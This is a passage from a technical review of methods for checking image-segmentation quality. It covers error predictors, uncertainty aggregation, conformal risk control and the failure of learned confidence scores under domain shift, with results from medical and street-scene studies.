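In these tests, QCResUNet always received all four modalities, whereas many of the masks came from segmenters that had only one or two, or that hadn't finished training. A hospital would normally use a fully trained segmenter with all four modalities, and its remaining errors would tend to be hard to recognise in any modality. A useful baseline would be to run such a segmenter on each scan and mark every voxel where its mask differs from the one being checked. Qiu and colleagues didn't include this comparison,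 so it remains unclear how much QCResUNet adds beyond what a good second segmenter would find.

Missing modalities also hurt QCResUNet itself. Leaving out the T1 scan reduced the correlation with the true Dice score from 0.968 to 0.948 on the internal set, but from 0.912 to 0.758 on WUSM. A missing modality can therefore do much more harm on unfamiliar scans.

One pass through a single network takes about 297 billion arithmetic operations, roughly as many as a ResNet-50 and less than half as many as the U-Net baseline. The published results combine three networks, which triples the number of operations.

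### How realistic are manufactured errors?

Training on manufactured errors is useful only if they resemble the errors a segmenter makes in use. Qiu and colleagues partly tested this with DeepMedic, a third segmenter whose masks they had kept out of training. On the internal scans, the correlation for these masks was 0.962 for Dice and 0.937 for surface Dice, slightly below the results for nnU-Net and nnFormer, the two segmenters used in training. QCResUNet had thus learned more than the typical errors of those two. But DeepMedic's masks came from the same seven sets of modalities, and the researchers made the external test masks by the same procedure. The external tests therefore combine new patients with mostly familiar kinds of error.

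In *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs*, Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues (2025) used only artificial errors. They argued that masks from one segmenter would teach a checker only that segmenter's weaknesses. They shrank or enlarged correct masks, cut holes in them and added stray blobs, aiming for five levels of quality. Their system, nnQC, learns to restore these masks with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the faulty mask, features of the scan and the position of the slice in the body. The restored mask stands in for the true one, and comparing it with the faulty mask gives a quality score.

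The voxels where the original and restored masks differ could serve as an error map, but Marcianò and colleagues measured only whole-mask scores. Their main tests also used artificially degraded masks. nnQC's Dice estimates had a mean error of 0.09 on prostate scans from a dataset it had not trained on, compared with 0.14 on the dataset it had trained on. Methods don't usually do better on unfamiliar data, so the new dataset may have been an easier test.

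In their most realistic test, Marcianò and colleagues used nnQC to rank the quality of masks from five sources on three heart datasets. The sources were three real segmenters, a simple atlas method and the experts themselves. nnQC got the order right on one dataset and swapped two neighbours on each of the others, where the swapped segmenters didn't differ significantly. This result is encouraging for choosing between segmenters, but the test didn't check whether nnQC can find an error within a mask. They also left out tumours and blood vessels, because these vary too much in shape for the model to learn what a good mask looks like.

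Random holes and blobs probably follow the edges in an image less closely than real errors do. A segmenter that mistakes a bright vessel for a tumour tends to trace the vessel's edge, so the mask fits the image even though the label is wrong. A random blob usually cuts across such edges. A checker can learn to spot that mismatch and do well on artificial errors without being able to recognise the vessel. Masks from half-trained networks, as in QCResUNet, should be more realistic, since those networks respond to the image.

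### Redrawing the image from the mask

Errors in a mask can be hard to recognise, but an image generated from that mask may look obviously different from the original. In *Synthesize then Compare*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build an error predictor, SynthCP. They trained a generator on pairs of correct masks and real images until it could draw a realistic street scene from a mask. At test time, the generator receives the segmenter's predicted mask. If the segmenter has labelled a person as a pole, the generator draws a pole, which doesn't match the photograph.

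Subtracting the generated image from the real one would flag many correctly labelled pixels, because the mask doesn't determine colours or textures. A blue car, for example, may be red in the generated image. Xia and colleagues therefore trained a comparison network to ignore such differences. It receives the real image, the generated image and the mask, and outputs an error map and an estimate of each class's intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by the area they cover together. The training target for each pixel is whether its predicted label was correct.

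Xia and colleagues trained their error predictor on real segmentation errors, which they collected by four-fold cross-validation on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. They trained a segmenter on three quarters of the images, ran it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this until every image had a mask from a segmenter that had not trained on it. This avoids the problem Corbière and colleagues had when they held out a tenth of their data and got too few errors. The drawback is that the errors come from segmenters trained on a quarter less data than the final one.

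The table compares four methods on the Cityscapes validation images, using two older segmenters. "Errors passing" is again measured at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct pixels. All values are percentages.

| Method | FCN-8: average precision, errors | FCN-8: errors passing | DeepLab-v2: average precision, errors | DeepLab-v2: errors passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 50.31 | 25.34 | 48.46 | 24.41 |
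| Confidence network trained on TCP | 48.54 | 32.21 | 45.57 | 36.98 |
| Image and mask | 52.17 | 22.34 | 48.76 | 21.56 |
| SynthCP: image, mask and generated image | 55.53 | 22.47 | 49.99 | 21.69 |

The confidence network trained on TCP did worse than plain MCP with both segmenters, although Corbière and colleagues had found a small gain on CamVid. Xia and colleagues suggest that TCP may be hard to fit on large images in their setting. Their third row best shows what resynthesis adds, because it uses the same kind of comparison network without the generated image. Adding that image raised average precision by 3.4 points for FCN-8 but only 1.2 for the more accurate DeepLab-v2, and it didn't reduce the share of errors that passed. Much of the improvement over MCP on that measure came from examining the image and mask together.

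SynthCP transferred reasonably well to a segmenter it had not trained on. It reached an average precision of 53.12% on FCN-8's masks when trained on DeepLab-v2's masks, compared with 55.53% when trained on FCN-8's. Both tests used Cityscapes images, so they don't measure transfer to a new domain.

The method depends heavily on the generator. If the generator draws a correctly labelled region badly, the comparison network may report an error where there is none. Xia and colleagues give this as a possible reason why SynthCP let slightly more errors pass than the network without synthesis. Replacing the generator with a weaker one, pix2pixHD, lowered average precision for FCN-8 to 51.31%, below the result with no generated image. The comparison network may also miss an error when the segmenter confuses two classes that look alike, such as wall and building, because the generated image can still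 resemble the original.

Resynthesis is hard to use against confident mistakes, as a further experiment on StreetHazards shows. This set of street scenes has test images containing 250 types of object that are absent from training. Xia and colleagues compared the real and generated images using the segmenter's final features. To catch 95% of the pixels of unfamiliar objects, the method had to flag 46.0% of the ordinary pixels, compared with 33.7% for MCP. The researchers reduced its rate to 28.4% by ignoring the generated image wherever MCP was above 0.999. But the segmenter is most certain at those pixels, so the correction also discards any evidence against its most confident errors.

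On medical scans, resynthesis worked best when combined with another method. Xia and colleagues split 281 scans of pancreatic tumours into 200 for training and 81 for testing, and predicted the Dice score of each tumour mask. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.61 for SynthCP and 0.63 for a model that had learned typical mask shapes. A simple ensemble that averaged image and shape information raised the correlation to 0.68. The two methods evidently make different mistakes, although these scores don't show where in the scan the errors are.

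Resynthesis also takes more computation than a confidence head. A generator needs roughly as much as a segmenter, so running it on every image about doubles the time. In 3D, memory limits make the generator hard to train.

### Classifying whole segments

*Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018) presents MetaSeg, which needs neither a second network nor the image. It works on segments, connected regions of one predicted class, such as a single car. For each segment, it predicts whether the segment overlaps any true region of that class, or predicts its IoU.

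MetaSeg computes its inputs from the segmenter's softmax output. It averages two measures over each segment: entropy and 1 − p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities. The second measure is close to 1 if the two leading classes are nearly tied and close to 0 if one class has almost all the probability. MetaSeg also uses the segment's size, predicted class and average class probabilities.

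It also computes separate averages for the boundary and the interior. Segmenters are usually uncertain at boundaries, even when they are right, and small segments consist mostly of boundary. Eight of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 square are on the boundary, compared with only 4% in a 100 × 100 square. A single average would therefore make small correct objects look unreliable.

Rottmann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to separate false segments from real ones and a linear regression to predict IoU. They used the segmenters' real errors on labeled images, half for fitting and half for testing, and repeated the split ten times. The segmenters had not trained on these images, so errors were not artificially rare. The table compares the full set of inputs with mean entropy alone. R² is the share of the variation in IoU that the linear regression explains.

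| Data and segmenter | False segments | AUROC, entropy only | AUROC, all inputs | R², entropy only | R², all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, Xception65 | 11,331 of 45,194 | 77.94% | 87.71% | 49.02% | 74.97% |
| Cityscapes, MobilenetV2 | 17,671 of 42,261 | 76.74% | 86.77% | 49.12% | 81.48% |
| BraTS 2017, 2D network | 2,603 of 22,242 | 86.73% | 91.93% | 77.30% | 84.15% |
| BraTS 2017, 3D network | 3,331 of 24,397 | 86.74% | 91.55% | 72.91% | 79.64% |

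On Cityscapes, MetaSeg's gains over entropy are large for such simple regressions, but it still misses many errors. At the default threshold, it missed 4,480 of the 11,331 false segments from Xception65 (40%) and 15% of those from the less accurate MobilenetV2. On the brain scans, it classified 89.39% of the 2D network's segments correctly, but calling every segment real would have been correct for 88.30%.

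MetaSeg can sometimes catch an error that isn't apparent from the softmax probabilities of single pixels. For example, a segment confidently classified as a bus but covering only a few pixels is unusually small for a bus. But if a false segment has high probabilities and a normal size, the regression can't distinguish it from a real one. A network such as QCResUNet could still find evidence in the image. Rottmann and colleagues tested MetaSeg only on data similar to their segmenters' training data, so these results don't show whether the fitted weights still work after a domain shift.

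Objects that the segmenter misses are a separate problem. If it labels a pedestrian as road, there is no pedestrian segment to score, and the road segment around the pedestrian counts as real because it overlaps true road. To find such objects, *MetaFusion* (2019) first adjusts the class probabilities for how common each class is, which makes the segmenter more likely to predict rare classes and produces extra candidate segments. It then uses a version of MetaSeg with a stronger classifier to discard the false ones.

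*False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (2022) adds candidate foreground objects found with the help of a depth estimation network, and again uses a MetaSeg-style classifier on the segments. Depth can reveal objects that the segmenter has merged with their surroundings. For example, a pedestrian whose clothes match the wall behind them is still closer to the camera than the wall.

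## How does a confidence map become a decision to flag?

A confidence map scores every pixel, but the user still has to decide whether to rely on the segmentation. To do that, the user has to choose whether to judge pixels, regions or whole images, how low a score should trigger a warning, and what to do after a warning.

### Pixels, regions or whole images

The most direct method is to flag every pixel whose confidence falls below a threshold and abstain at those pixels. A robot's route planner, for instance, can treat them as unknown ground. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) uses a similar method for polyp masks. It shrinks the predicted mask, either by raising the score a pixel needs to be included or by trimming the mask's edge, so that few falsely included pixels remain.

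Scattered pixels are hard to inspect, so a system can join neighbouring low-confidence pixels into regions and drop the smallest ones. A minimum size of 50 pixels removes speckle, but it also removes the flag on a distant pedestrian who covers only 40 pixels.

To decide whether to flag a whole image, the system has to reduce the map to one number. *ValUES* favours deciding at the image level and doubts that deferring single pixels has a plausible use. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a system rejects part of an image, a specialist has to review the image anyway. This argument is convincing when the specialist would check everything. With a large 3D scan and little time, marked regions may still help by showing where to look first.

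The system can discard a flagged image, send it to a person, or pass it to a second system. A second system helps only if it makes different errors. A lidar sensor measures distance with its own light, so darkness affects it less than it affects a camera. A second camera network trained on the same source images may fail on the same night scenes.

### Reducing the map to one score

The usual image score is the mean confidence over all pixels, which can hide a small failed object. Suppose the failed object covers 1% of the pixels and has a confidence of 0.1, while the rest have 0.99. The mean is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.981. A correctly segmented image could easily score lower. If 5% of its pixels lie on boundaries and have a confidence of 0.7, and the rest have 0.99, its mean is 0.976. The mean would then rank the image with the failed object as more reliable.

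The table compares several ways to aggregate these two maps. It uses uncertainty, defined here as 1 minus confidence, so higher values are worse. Both images have 100 × 100 pixels and two classes. The failed object is a 10 × 10 square with its own predicted class. In the correct image, the boundaries are straight vertical strips, two pixels wide and well separated. Both classes in that image have the same average uncertainty.

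| Aggregation | Image with a failed object | Correct image |
|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 0.0189 | 0.0245 |
| Mean of pixels above 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| Mean of the most uncertain 10% | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| Mean of the most uncertain 1% | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| Highest mean in any 10 × 10 patch | 0.900 | 0.068 |
| Mean of the class averages, equal weights | 0.455 | 0.0245 |

Only the global mean and the mean of the top 10% rank the images in the wrong order. But every alternative has a weakness, and Guarino and colleagues analyse several of them.

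A score that averages only the pixel uncertainties above a threshold can fall when every pixel becomes more uncertain. If one pixel is at 0.9, nine are at 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, only the first pixel counts and the score is 0.9. If all ten values then rise by 0.1, all ten pixels count and the score drops to 0.595.

The **mean above a quantile** averages a fixed share of the pixels, so it depends on how much background the image contains. In the table, the most uncertain 10% of the first image consists of 100 object pixels and 900 ordinary ones. Cropping out background equal to half the image would raise the score from 0.099 to 0.188 without changing the object.

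The **patch maximum** method slides a window over the map, averages the values at each position, and uses the highest average as the score. It works best when the window is about as large as the failure. A 50 × 50 window would lower the failed object's score from 0.9 to 0.046, while a one-pixel window would make the score sensitive to any stray value.

The **class-weighted mean** averages the uncertainty within each predicted class and then combines those averages. Equal weights give a small class as much influence as a large one, while weighting by area gives the ordinary mean over all included pixels. Guarino and colleagues leave out the background class, which removes much of the dilution. Both versions depend on the predicted mask, so if the segmenter labels the failed object as part of the surrounding class, there is no separate class average to raise the score.

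A related score averages the uncertainty of the most uncertain pixels anywhere in the image, using as many pixels as the predicted mask labels as foreground. For example, if the predicted foreground covers 1% of the image, the score averages over the most uncertain 1% of pixels.

### Which aggregation works best?

Guarino and colleagues compared these scores in ten test settings, with images that included cell nuclei, lung nodules, microorganisms, crops and street scenes. In the main experiments, they computed uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. They measured how well each score separated shifted images from familiar ones, and how well it ranked a mixture of both by segmentation error. They evaluated the ranking with the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, using 1 minus the Dice score as the risk.

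The global mean was close to random guessing at detecting shifted images in six of the ten settings, and it was among the weakest scores for finding failures. The foreground-share score ranked failures best, and equal class weights did well on both tasks. Weighting by class area was good at detecting shifted images but poor at finding failures. The researchers attribute the poor failure detection to frequent errors in small objects. The mean above a threshold came last for detecting shifted images, but it ranked failures well where errors clustered at uncertain object boundaries.

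Guarino and colleagues also measured how far uncertainty clusters, follows edges or varies locally. The edge measure alone separated GTA5 from Cityscapes, because the uncertainty maps of Cityscapes' real photographs looked blurrier. The researchers combined all 16 scores by fitting a Gaussian mixture, a flexible probability distribution, to the scores of familiar images. An image gets a high combined score if its 16 scores are improbable under that distribution.

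The combined score was among the best on both tasks, but not always on the same images. On tissue images from a new medical centre, it ranked the segmentation errors well but was poor at recognising that the images came from a new centre. This is another case where detecting unfamiliar images and detecting wrong predictions need different scores. The mixture also needs a large, representative set of familiar images.

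Repeating the experiments with MCP, ensembles and test-time augmentation (averaging predictions over altered copies of the image) gave similar trends. None of these signals comes from a separate confidence network, so the ranking of aggregation methods may differ for learned maps. *ValUES* found that the best method can change under shift. The patch maximum detected failures better on lung nodules with an unfamiliar texture, while the mean above a threshold did better on nodules like those in training. Since aggregation needs no retraining, *ValUES* recommends testing several methods on the data at hand.

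### When the score measures size

Summing uncertainty instead of averaging it gives larger objects higher scores. *ValUES* found that the sum increased with object size in images with a single foreground object, so it didn't use the sum for lung nodules.

Averages can also depend on object size, and so can the Dice score used to measure quality. If a mask misses the outermost layer of pixels in a square object, the Dice score is 0.78 for a 10 × 10 square and 0.98 for a 100 × 100 square, although the boundary error is one pixel in both cases. A confidence score that only reflected object size would therefore correlate with Dice.

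Geißler, Hirsch and colleagues measured this effect across a domain shift in *Structure Size as Confounder in Uncertainty Based Segmentation Quality Prediction* (2024). They trained segmenters on 1,204 CT scans, randomly altering image intensities to help the segmenters transfer, and tested them on 30 whole-body MRI scans. Radiological technologists had outlined 28 types of structure in the MRI scans, from adrenal glands to the liver.

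The researchers tested three confidence scores, each computed from ten predictions: ensemble agreement, the variation in predicted volume, and the average mutual information in the predicted structure. Mutual information is high where the individual predictions disagree. Across all structures, the scores computed from ensemble predictions correlated with volume at 0.74 to 0.81, and the Dice score correlated with volume at 0.78. They then computed partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that volume can explain.

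| Ensemble-based score | Correlation with Dice | After controlling for volume |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble agreement | 0.941 | 0.726 |
| Mutual information | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Variation in volume | 0.801 | 0.541 |

Controlling for volume lowered every correlation and reversed the order of the top two scores. The scores still contained much useful information about quality, even on MRI scans, but less than the raw correlations suggested. The effect was weaker within a single type of structure, where the median correlation between volume and the ensemble's scores was only 0.23 to 0.30.

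A single threshold for all organs can flag adrenal glands because they are small, while letting a poor liver mask pass. Separate thresholds for each structure account for size differences between organs, but not between large and small livers. Geißler and colleagues also recommend checking scores against average surface distance, which correlated only weakly with volume.

### Choosing a threshold on labelled data

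Once each image has a score, the user can set the threshold to reach a chosen coverage or risk. Suppose there are 200 labelled validation images that neither network has trained on. To accept 90% of them, the user sorts them by confidence and places the threshold just above the lowest 20 scores. To limit risk, the user raises the threshold until few enough of the accepted images are failures. If 16 of the 200 images are failures and 12 of those are among the lowest 40 scores, rejecting those 40 images leaves 4 failures in 160, or 2.5%.

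A risk estimate from the images used to choose the threshold is probably too low, because the user picked the threshold to suit those images. A second labelled set gives a fairer estimate. On a new domain, coverage is easier to control than risk, because the user can sort unlabelled target images by score and reject, for example, the lowest tenth. Checking risk takes labels, since it depends on which predictions are wrong. A threshold fixed on source images may admit more errors after a shift.

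The costs can also set the threshold. If an unnoticed failure costs 20 times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 20. This rule requires a calibrated probability of failure.

Flagging whole images also requires a definition of failure. A common one is a Dice score below a fixed cut-off, but even experts agree more closely on some images than on others. In *Difficulty Estimation for Image-Specific Medical Image Segmentation Quality Control*, Fournel, Bartoli and colleagues studied 7,740 CT slices on which three radiologists had outlined COVID-19 lesions. Agreement with the reference radiologist averaged a Dice score of 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between slices. The researchers trained models to predict this agreement for each slice and used the prediction as that slice's cut-off.

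Replacing a single cut-off of 0.68 with individual ones raised the share of good slices accepted from 76.2% to 87.7%, and the share of bad slices rejected from 73.8% to 87.3%. These figures come from a simulation in which Fournel and colleagues drew a random Dice score for each slice and assumed that the quality checker knew it exactly. In practice, errors in the estimated Dice score would reduce both shares.

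### An example from radiotherapy

In online adaptive radiotherapy, clinicians take a new MRI scan before each treatment and adjust the plan while the patient lies in position, so they have little time to correct a mask. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty could guide mask checking for prostate cancer. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running the segmentation network 50 times, rather than training a separate confidence network.

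The dataset had 216 scans of 36 patients from Uppsala University Hospital. The researchers used 124 scans from 22 patients for training, 27 from 4 for validation and 65 from 10 for testing, and kept each patient's scans in the same set. As out-of-distribution (OOD) data, they used scans of ten healthy volunteers made with a different MRI sequence. The segmenter was much less accurate on these scans.

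| Structure | Dice, patients | Dice, volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate (treatment target) | 85.7% | 64.6% |
| Bladder | 94.8% | 78.3% |
| Rectum | 86.6% | 63.7% |

To find errors on the patients' scans, van Lente and colleagues computed an entropy value for each pixel and class. At least 97% of correct predictions had an entropy of 0.05 or below, and at least 70% of wrong ones were above 0.10. After examining these distributions, they tried thresholds from 0.30 to 0.36 and computed Dice separately for the pixels below each threshold (certain) and above it (uncertain). Dice was much higher for the certain pixels at every threshold, and the gap widened as the threshold rose.

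The formula explains part of that widening. For a class with probability p, the value is −p ln p (the reported values fit natural logarithms), which peaks at 0.368 and is 0.347 at p = 0.5. A threshold of 0.30 flags pixels with p between about 0.17 and 0.61, which includes a background pixel with a bladder probability of 0.2 but not a pixel labelled bladder with a probability of 0.65. Thresholds of 0.35 or higher can flag only pixels with p below one half, which the segmenter rarely assigns to the class. The uncertain group then contains few correctly labelled bladder pixels, so its Dice score falls almost automatically. The Dice scores of the two groups also don't show how much of each scan a clinician would have to inspect.

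For OOD detection, Van Lente and colleagues averaged mutual information over each scan. This global mean separated all the volunteers' scans from the patients'. It could work here because a different MRI sequence changes the whole scan, whereas a small failed object changes only a few pixels. They caution that they tested only one OOD dataset, in which both the contrast and the anatomy differed.

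They suggest using the scan-level score to recognise OOD scans and the pixel-level flags to find errors in the others. The experiment supports each step separately, but it didn't test the pixel flags on OOD scans, or whether flagging saves clinicians time.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control replaces a threshold chosen by eye with one that has a proven bound. It requires a loss for each image that lies between 0 and a maximum B and never rises as the system flags more pixels. The share of an image's wrong pixels that the system leaves unflagged qualifies, since flagging more pixels never raises it. The error rate among unflagged pixels can't serve as the loss because it can rise when the system flags more.

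With n labelled calibration images, the user takes the least cautious threshold for which

(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The added B treats the new image as if it had the worst possible loss. The average loss on a new image is then at most α. With 100 images, B = 1 and α = 10%, the average calibration loss may be up to 9.1%. As *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) notes, n must be at least B/α − 1. Here that is nine images, and with only nine the loss must be zero on every one.

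The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Scans drawn at random from one hospital meet this condition. Calibrating at one hospital and using the threshold at another generally violates it, and adding calibration scans from the first hospital doesn't fix the problem.

The bound also applies only to the average, so it can hold even when the system misses most of the errors in one group. Suppose an image has 900 wrong pixels near the predicted outline and 100 far from it. A system that marks every wrong pixel near the outline and none of the distant ones misses only 10% of the errors, but a reviewer who follows the outline would never find those 100.

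*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) found this pattern with a learned error map. A separate network produces the map from the image, the segmenter's probabilities, the mask and each pixel's distance from the outline. It was trained on masks from five segmenters, each applied to images that segmenter had not seen, much like the cross-validation in SynthCP. The paper compared one threshold for the whole image with separate thresholds near the outline and away from it.

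| Result | Skin lesions: one threshold | Skin lesions: two | Breast ultrasound: one threshold | Breast ultrasound: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed away from the outline | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Missed lesion parts detected | 72.2% | 81.8% | 61.1% | 76.3% |

The single threshold met its overall target on both datasets but missed about a third of the distant errors. Using two thresholds increased the average marked area by 1.6 percentage points for skin lesions and 4.9 for ultrasound. But in the most heavily marked 5% of images, the marks covered at least 23.5% of the image for skin lesions and 38.5% for ultrasound, which leaves a reviewer much to check. The ultrasound dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers had to assume that its images were independent.

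Small objects raise a similar problem. If 90 images with large objects have an average loss of 2% and ten with small objects have an average loss of 70%, the overall average is 8.8%, which meets a 10% target. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) groups images by properties such as object volume and controls the mean of the group averages. In this example that mean is 36%, so the threshold would have to be more conservative.

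Controlling risk separately for each group doesn't protect against domain shift. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) set a probability threshold for each of 12 organs so that the mask would miss at most 10% of the organ's voxels on average. All organs met this limit on AMOS, the source dataset, but seven exceeded it on RAOS, a set of 163 clinical scans. The average share of duodenum voxels missed rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Two other organs, the adrenal glands, had a threshold of zero, so their masks included every voxel and couldn't miss any.

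With 59 source scans for calibration instead of up to 236, typically only two organs exceeded the limit. The smaller set seemed to transfer better because small samples require more cautious thresholds, which included more false voxels. A fair test therefore has to report the amount of false marking as well as the missed errors.

### Checking the threshold with a few labelled target images

A small labelled sample from the target domain can show whether a threshold still works. The user fixes the threshold, draws accepted images at random and has someone label them. If the true failure rate among accepted images is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 60, this chance falls to 5% at p = 4.9%, so finding no failures in 60 images gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 4.9%. One failure in 60 raises the bound to about 7.7%. A bound of 1%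 requires 299 images without a failure.

The 60 images may contain 120 million pixels, but pixels in one image aren't independent because they share the same fog, scanner and mistakes. If the errors of two pixels from the same image have an average correlation of 0.1, the 60 images provide about as much information about the pixel error rate as 600 independent pixels (60/0.1), and more pixels per image would barely improve the estimate.

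Images can be related too. The 65 test scans in the radiotherapy study came from only ten patients, so counting patients is safer than counting scans. Frames from a single drive have the same problem. The study also separated ten volunteers perfectly, but even if the researchers had fixed the threshold beforehand, no misses in ten would still have been compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

If the check fails, labelled target images can also be used to set a new threshold. In skin lesion segmentation, the thresholds of Paul and colleagues gave a missed share above both of their targets on an external dataset, PH². Recalibrating with 100 PH² images brought the average missed share below both targets.

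Adhikary and colleagues needed 10 to 15 local scans to set a usable threshold for six organs, including the liver and kidneys, when they used conformal risk control and required at least half of the marked voxels to be correct. A stricter method, which limits the average loss for at least 90% of possible calibration sets, needed 25 scans. With 25 scans each, up to 17.4% of cases exceeded the 10% limit under conformal risk control, compared with at most 1.0% under the stricter method. For the gallbladder, duodenum and both adrenal glands, even 100 local scans didn't give a usable threshold.

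These scans all came from one site, so another hospital might need more. An independent check of a reset threshold also requires images that weren't used to reset it.

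## Why can confidence learned on source images fail on target images?

A confidence threshold that worked on source images can accept more segmentation errors on target images, even though neither network has changed. Whether it does depends on how much of what the confidence network learned from the source images still holds for the target images.

### What the network learns, and when it carries over

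A confidence network trained with squared error learns the average TCP of source pixels that share the same features:

c(h) = Σₖ P_S(k | h) pₖ(h)

Here h stands for the features, P_S(k | h) is the share of source pixels with features h whose true class is k, and pₖ(h) is the segmentation network's probability for class k. On target images, the correct value is the same sum with the target shares P_T(k | h) in place of P_S(k | h). The segmentation network's weights are frozen, so identical features produce identical probabilities, and only the shares can differ.

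The learned scores therefore stay correct on the target if two conditions hold:

1. Pixels with the same features have the same mix of true classes in both domains.
2. All features that occur in the target also occur in the source. For any others, the source data don't determine a score.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that similar conditions make it possible to estimate a classifier's accuracy on target images without target labels.

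In practice, the source images also need enough pixels with each kind of feature. Suppose the confidence scores are off by 0.5 for features found at 0.1% of source pixels. This error adds only 0.00025 to the squared-error training loss, so training may barely correct it. If 30% of target pixels have these features, the same error adds 0.075 to the loss on target images, 300 times as much.

The ranking can stay correct under some violations of the first condition. If the correct value of every score fell by half, the learned scores would be far too high but still in the right order. The ranking gets worse when the correct values fall much more for some features than for others.

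A confidence network's advantage over the segmentation network's own probabilities may depend especially on the source images. Those probabilities already imply an expected TCP of Σ pₖ². In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) studied the equivalent question for predicting a classifier's loss, mainly with two classes. They proved that a second model can clearly beat the classifier's own estimate only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the second model's features can pick out. In their experiments, the advantage grew as the classifier's miscalibration increased.

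By this reasoning, a confidence network learns to correct the segmentation network's miscalibration on source images. Target images may need very different corrections, since de Jorge and colleagues saw calibration error increase fortyfold from Cityscapes to ACDC. Gollakota and colleagues didn't study domain shift, so applying this reasoning to target images is an inference.

### The relation between features and correctness changes

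Suppose the segmentation network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to road and 0.1 to pavement for all pixels with certain features. In the source images, 95% of these pixels are road, so their average TCP is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86. In the target images, rain makes pavement look like road, and only half of the pixels with these features are road. Their average TCP falls to 0.50, but the confidence network still predicts 0.86 because it receives the same features.

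The relation can also change even if the images stay the same. If one hospital counts the swelling around a tumour as part of the tumour and another doesn't, a mask that is right at the first hospital can be wrong at the second.

Experiments on image classification support this explanation, at least for softmax confidence. Garg and colleagues tested a method that assumes predictions with similar confidence are right equally often in the source and the target. It reweights the source images to match the target's confidence values, then uses their weighted error rate as its estimate for the target. On Living-17, a dataset of broad animal categories, its estimates were off by an average of 11.05 percentage points for altered images of familiar subclasses and 26.96 points for subclasses absent from training. Part of the error may come from how the method groups confidence values, but the assumption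 evidently worked much less well for new subclasses.

These tests didn't use a learned confidence score. Corbière and colleagues warn that ConfidNet's estimates may also degrade badly under domain shift, so they added an adaptation step in ConDA.

### Features fall outside the training range

An unfamiliar MRI sequence or a dirty lens can produce features that no source image produced. The score then depends on how the confidence network extrapolates.

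In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, across eight datasets, networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best single answer the networks could give without seeing the input. The researchers traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so fixed bias terms accounted for more of the output. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, were an exception.

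For a classifier, the constant is the set of class frequencies in the training data, so MCP usually falls. For a network trained to predict TCP, the constant would be the mean source TCP, which is high. If 95% of source pixels are correct and average a TCP of 0.94, and the other 5% average 0.15, the mean is 0.90. Pixels in an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar image would then score below most correct pixels but above many uncertain boundary pixels. If the whole image were unfamiliar, every pixel would score about 0.90 and the map couldn't rank them. Kang and colleagues didn't test networks that predict TCP, so this too is an inference from their result.

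They did show that a different training target can make the drift useful. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for each class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5. Abstaining has a reward of 0, so it becomes the best option as the outputs approach these constants.

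The drift toward the class frequencies can be far from complete. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test with random noise, the digit classifier's mean MCP was still 91%, whereas the class frequencies alone would give about 10%.

### The encoder maps unfamiliar objects to familiar features

An encoder trained to separate a fixed set of classes can discard any information that doesn't help separate them. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a possible result, feature collapse, in which the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

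If a cow on a road gets the same features as a pedestrian, the segmentation network labels it a person and the confidence network gives it a pedestrian's high score. The first condition for transfer fails because the features now belong to cows as well as people, although the second still holds because these features occur in the source. No confidence network that uses only these features can tell the cow from a pedestrian, however many source images it trains on. A detector that looks for unusual features would also miss the cow.

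That much follows directly from identical inputs, but experiments are needed to show how often real encoders collapse features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) measured how densely the features of familiar images cluster around those of new images. Familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped in density, but the overlap disappeared after the researchers regularised the feature space, which helps keep different inputs apart. The overlap is consistent with collapse but doesn't prove it, because two different sets of features can have the same density. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) extends the method to segmentation and raises the same concern about overconfidence on collapsed features.

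Even a detector that takes the image as input can miss objects that resemble a known class. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), which uses much the same idea as SynthCP, reports that its detector sometimes missed animals labelled as people and transported hay labelled as vegetation. A planner would still have treated the animal as an obstacle, but with the wrong class.

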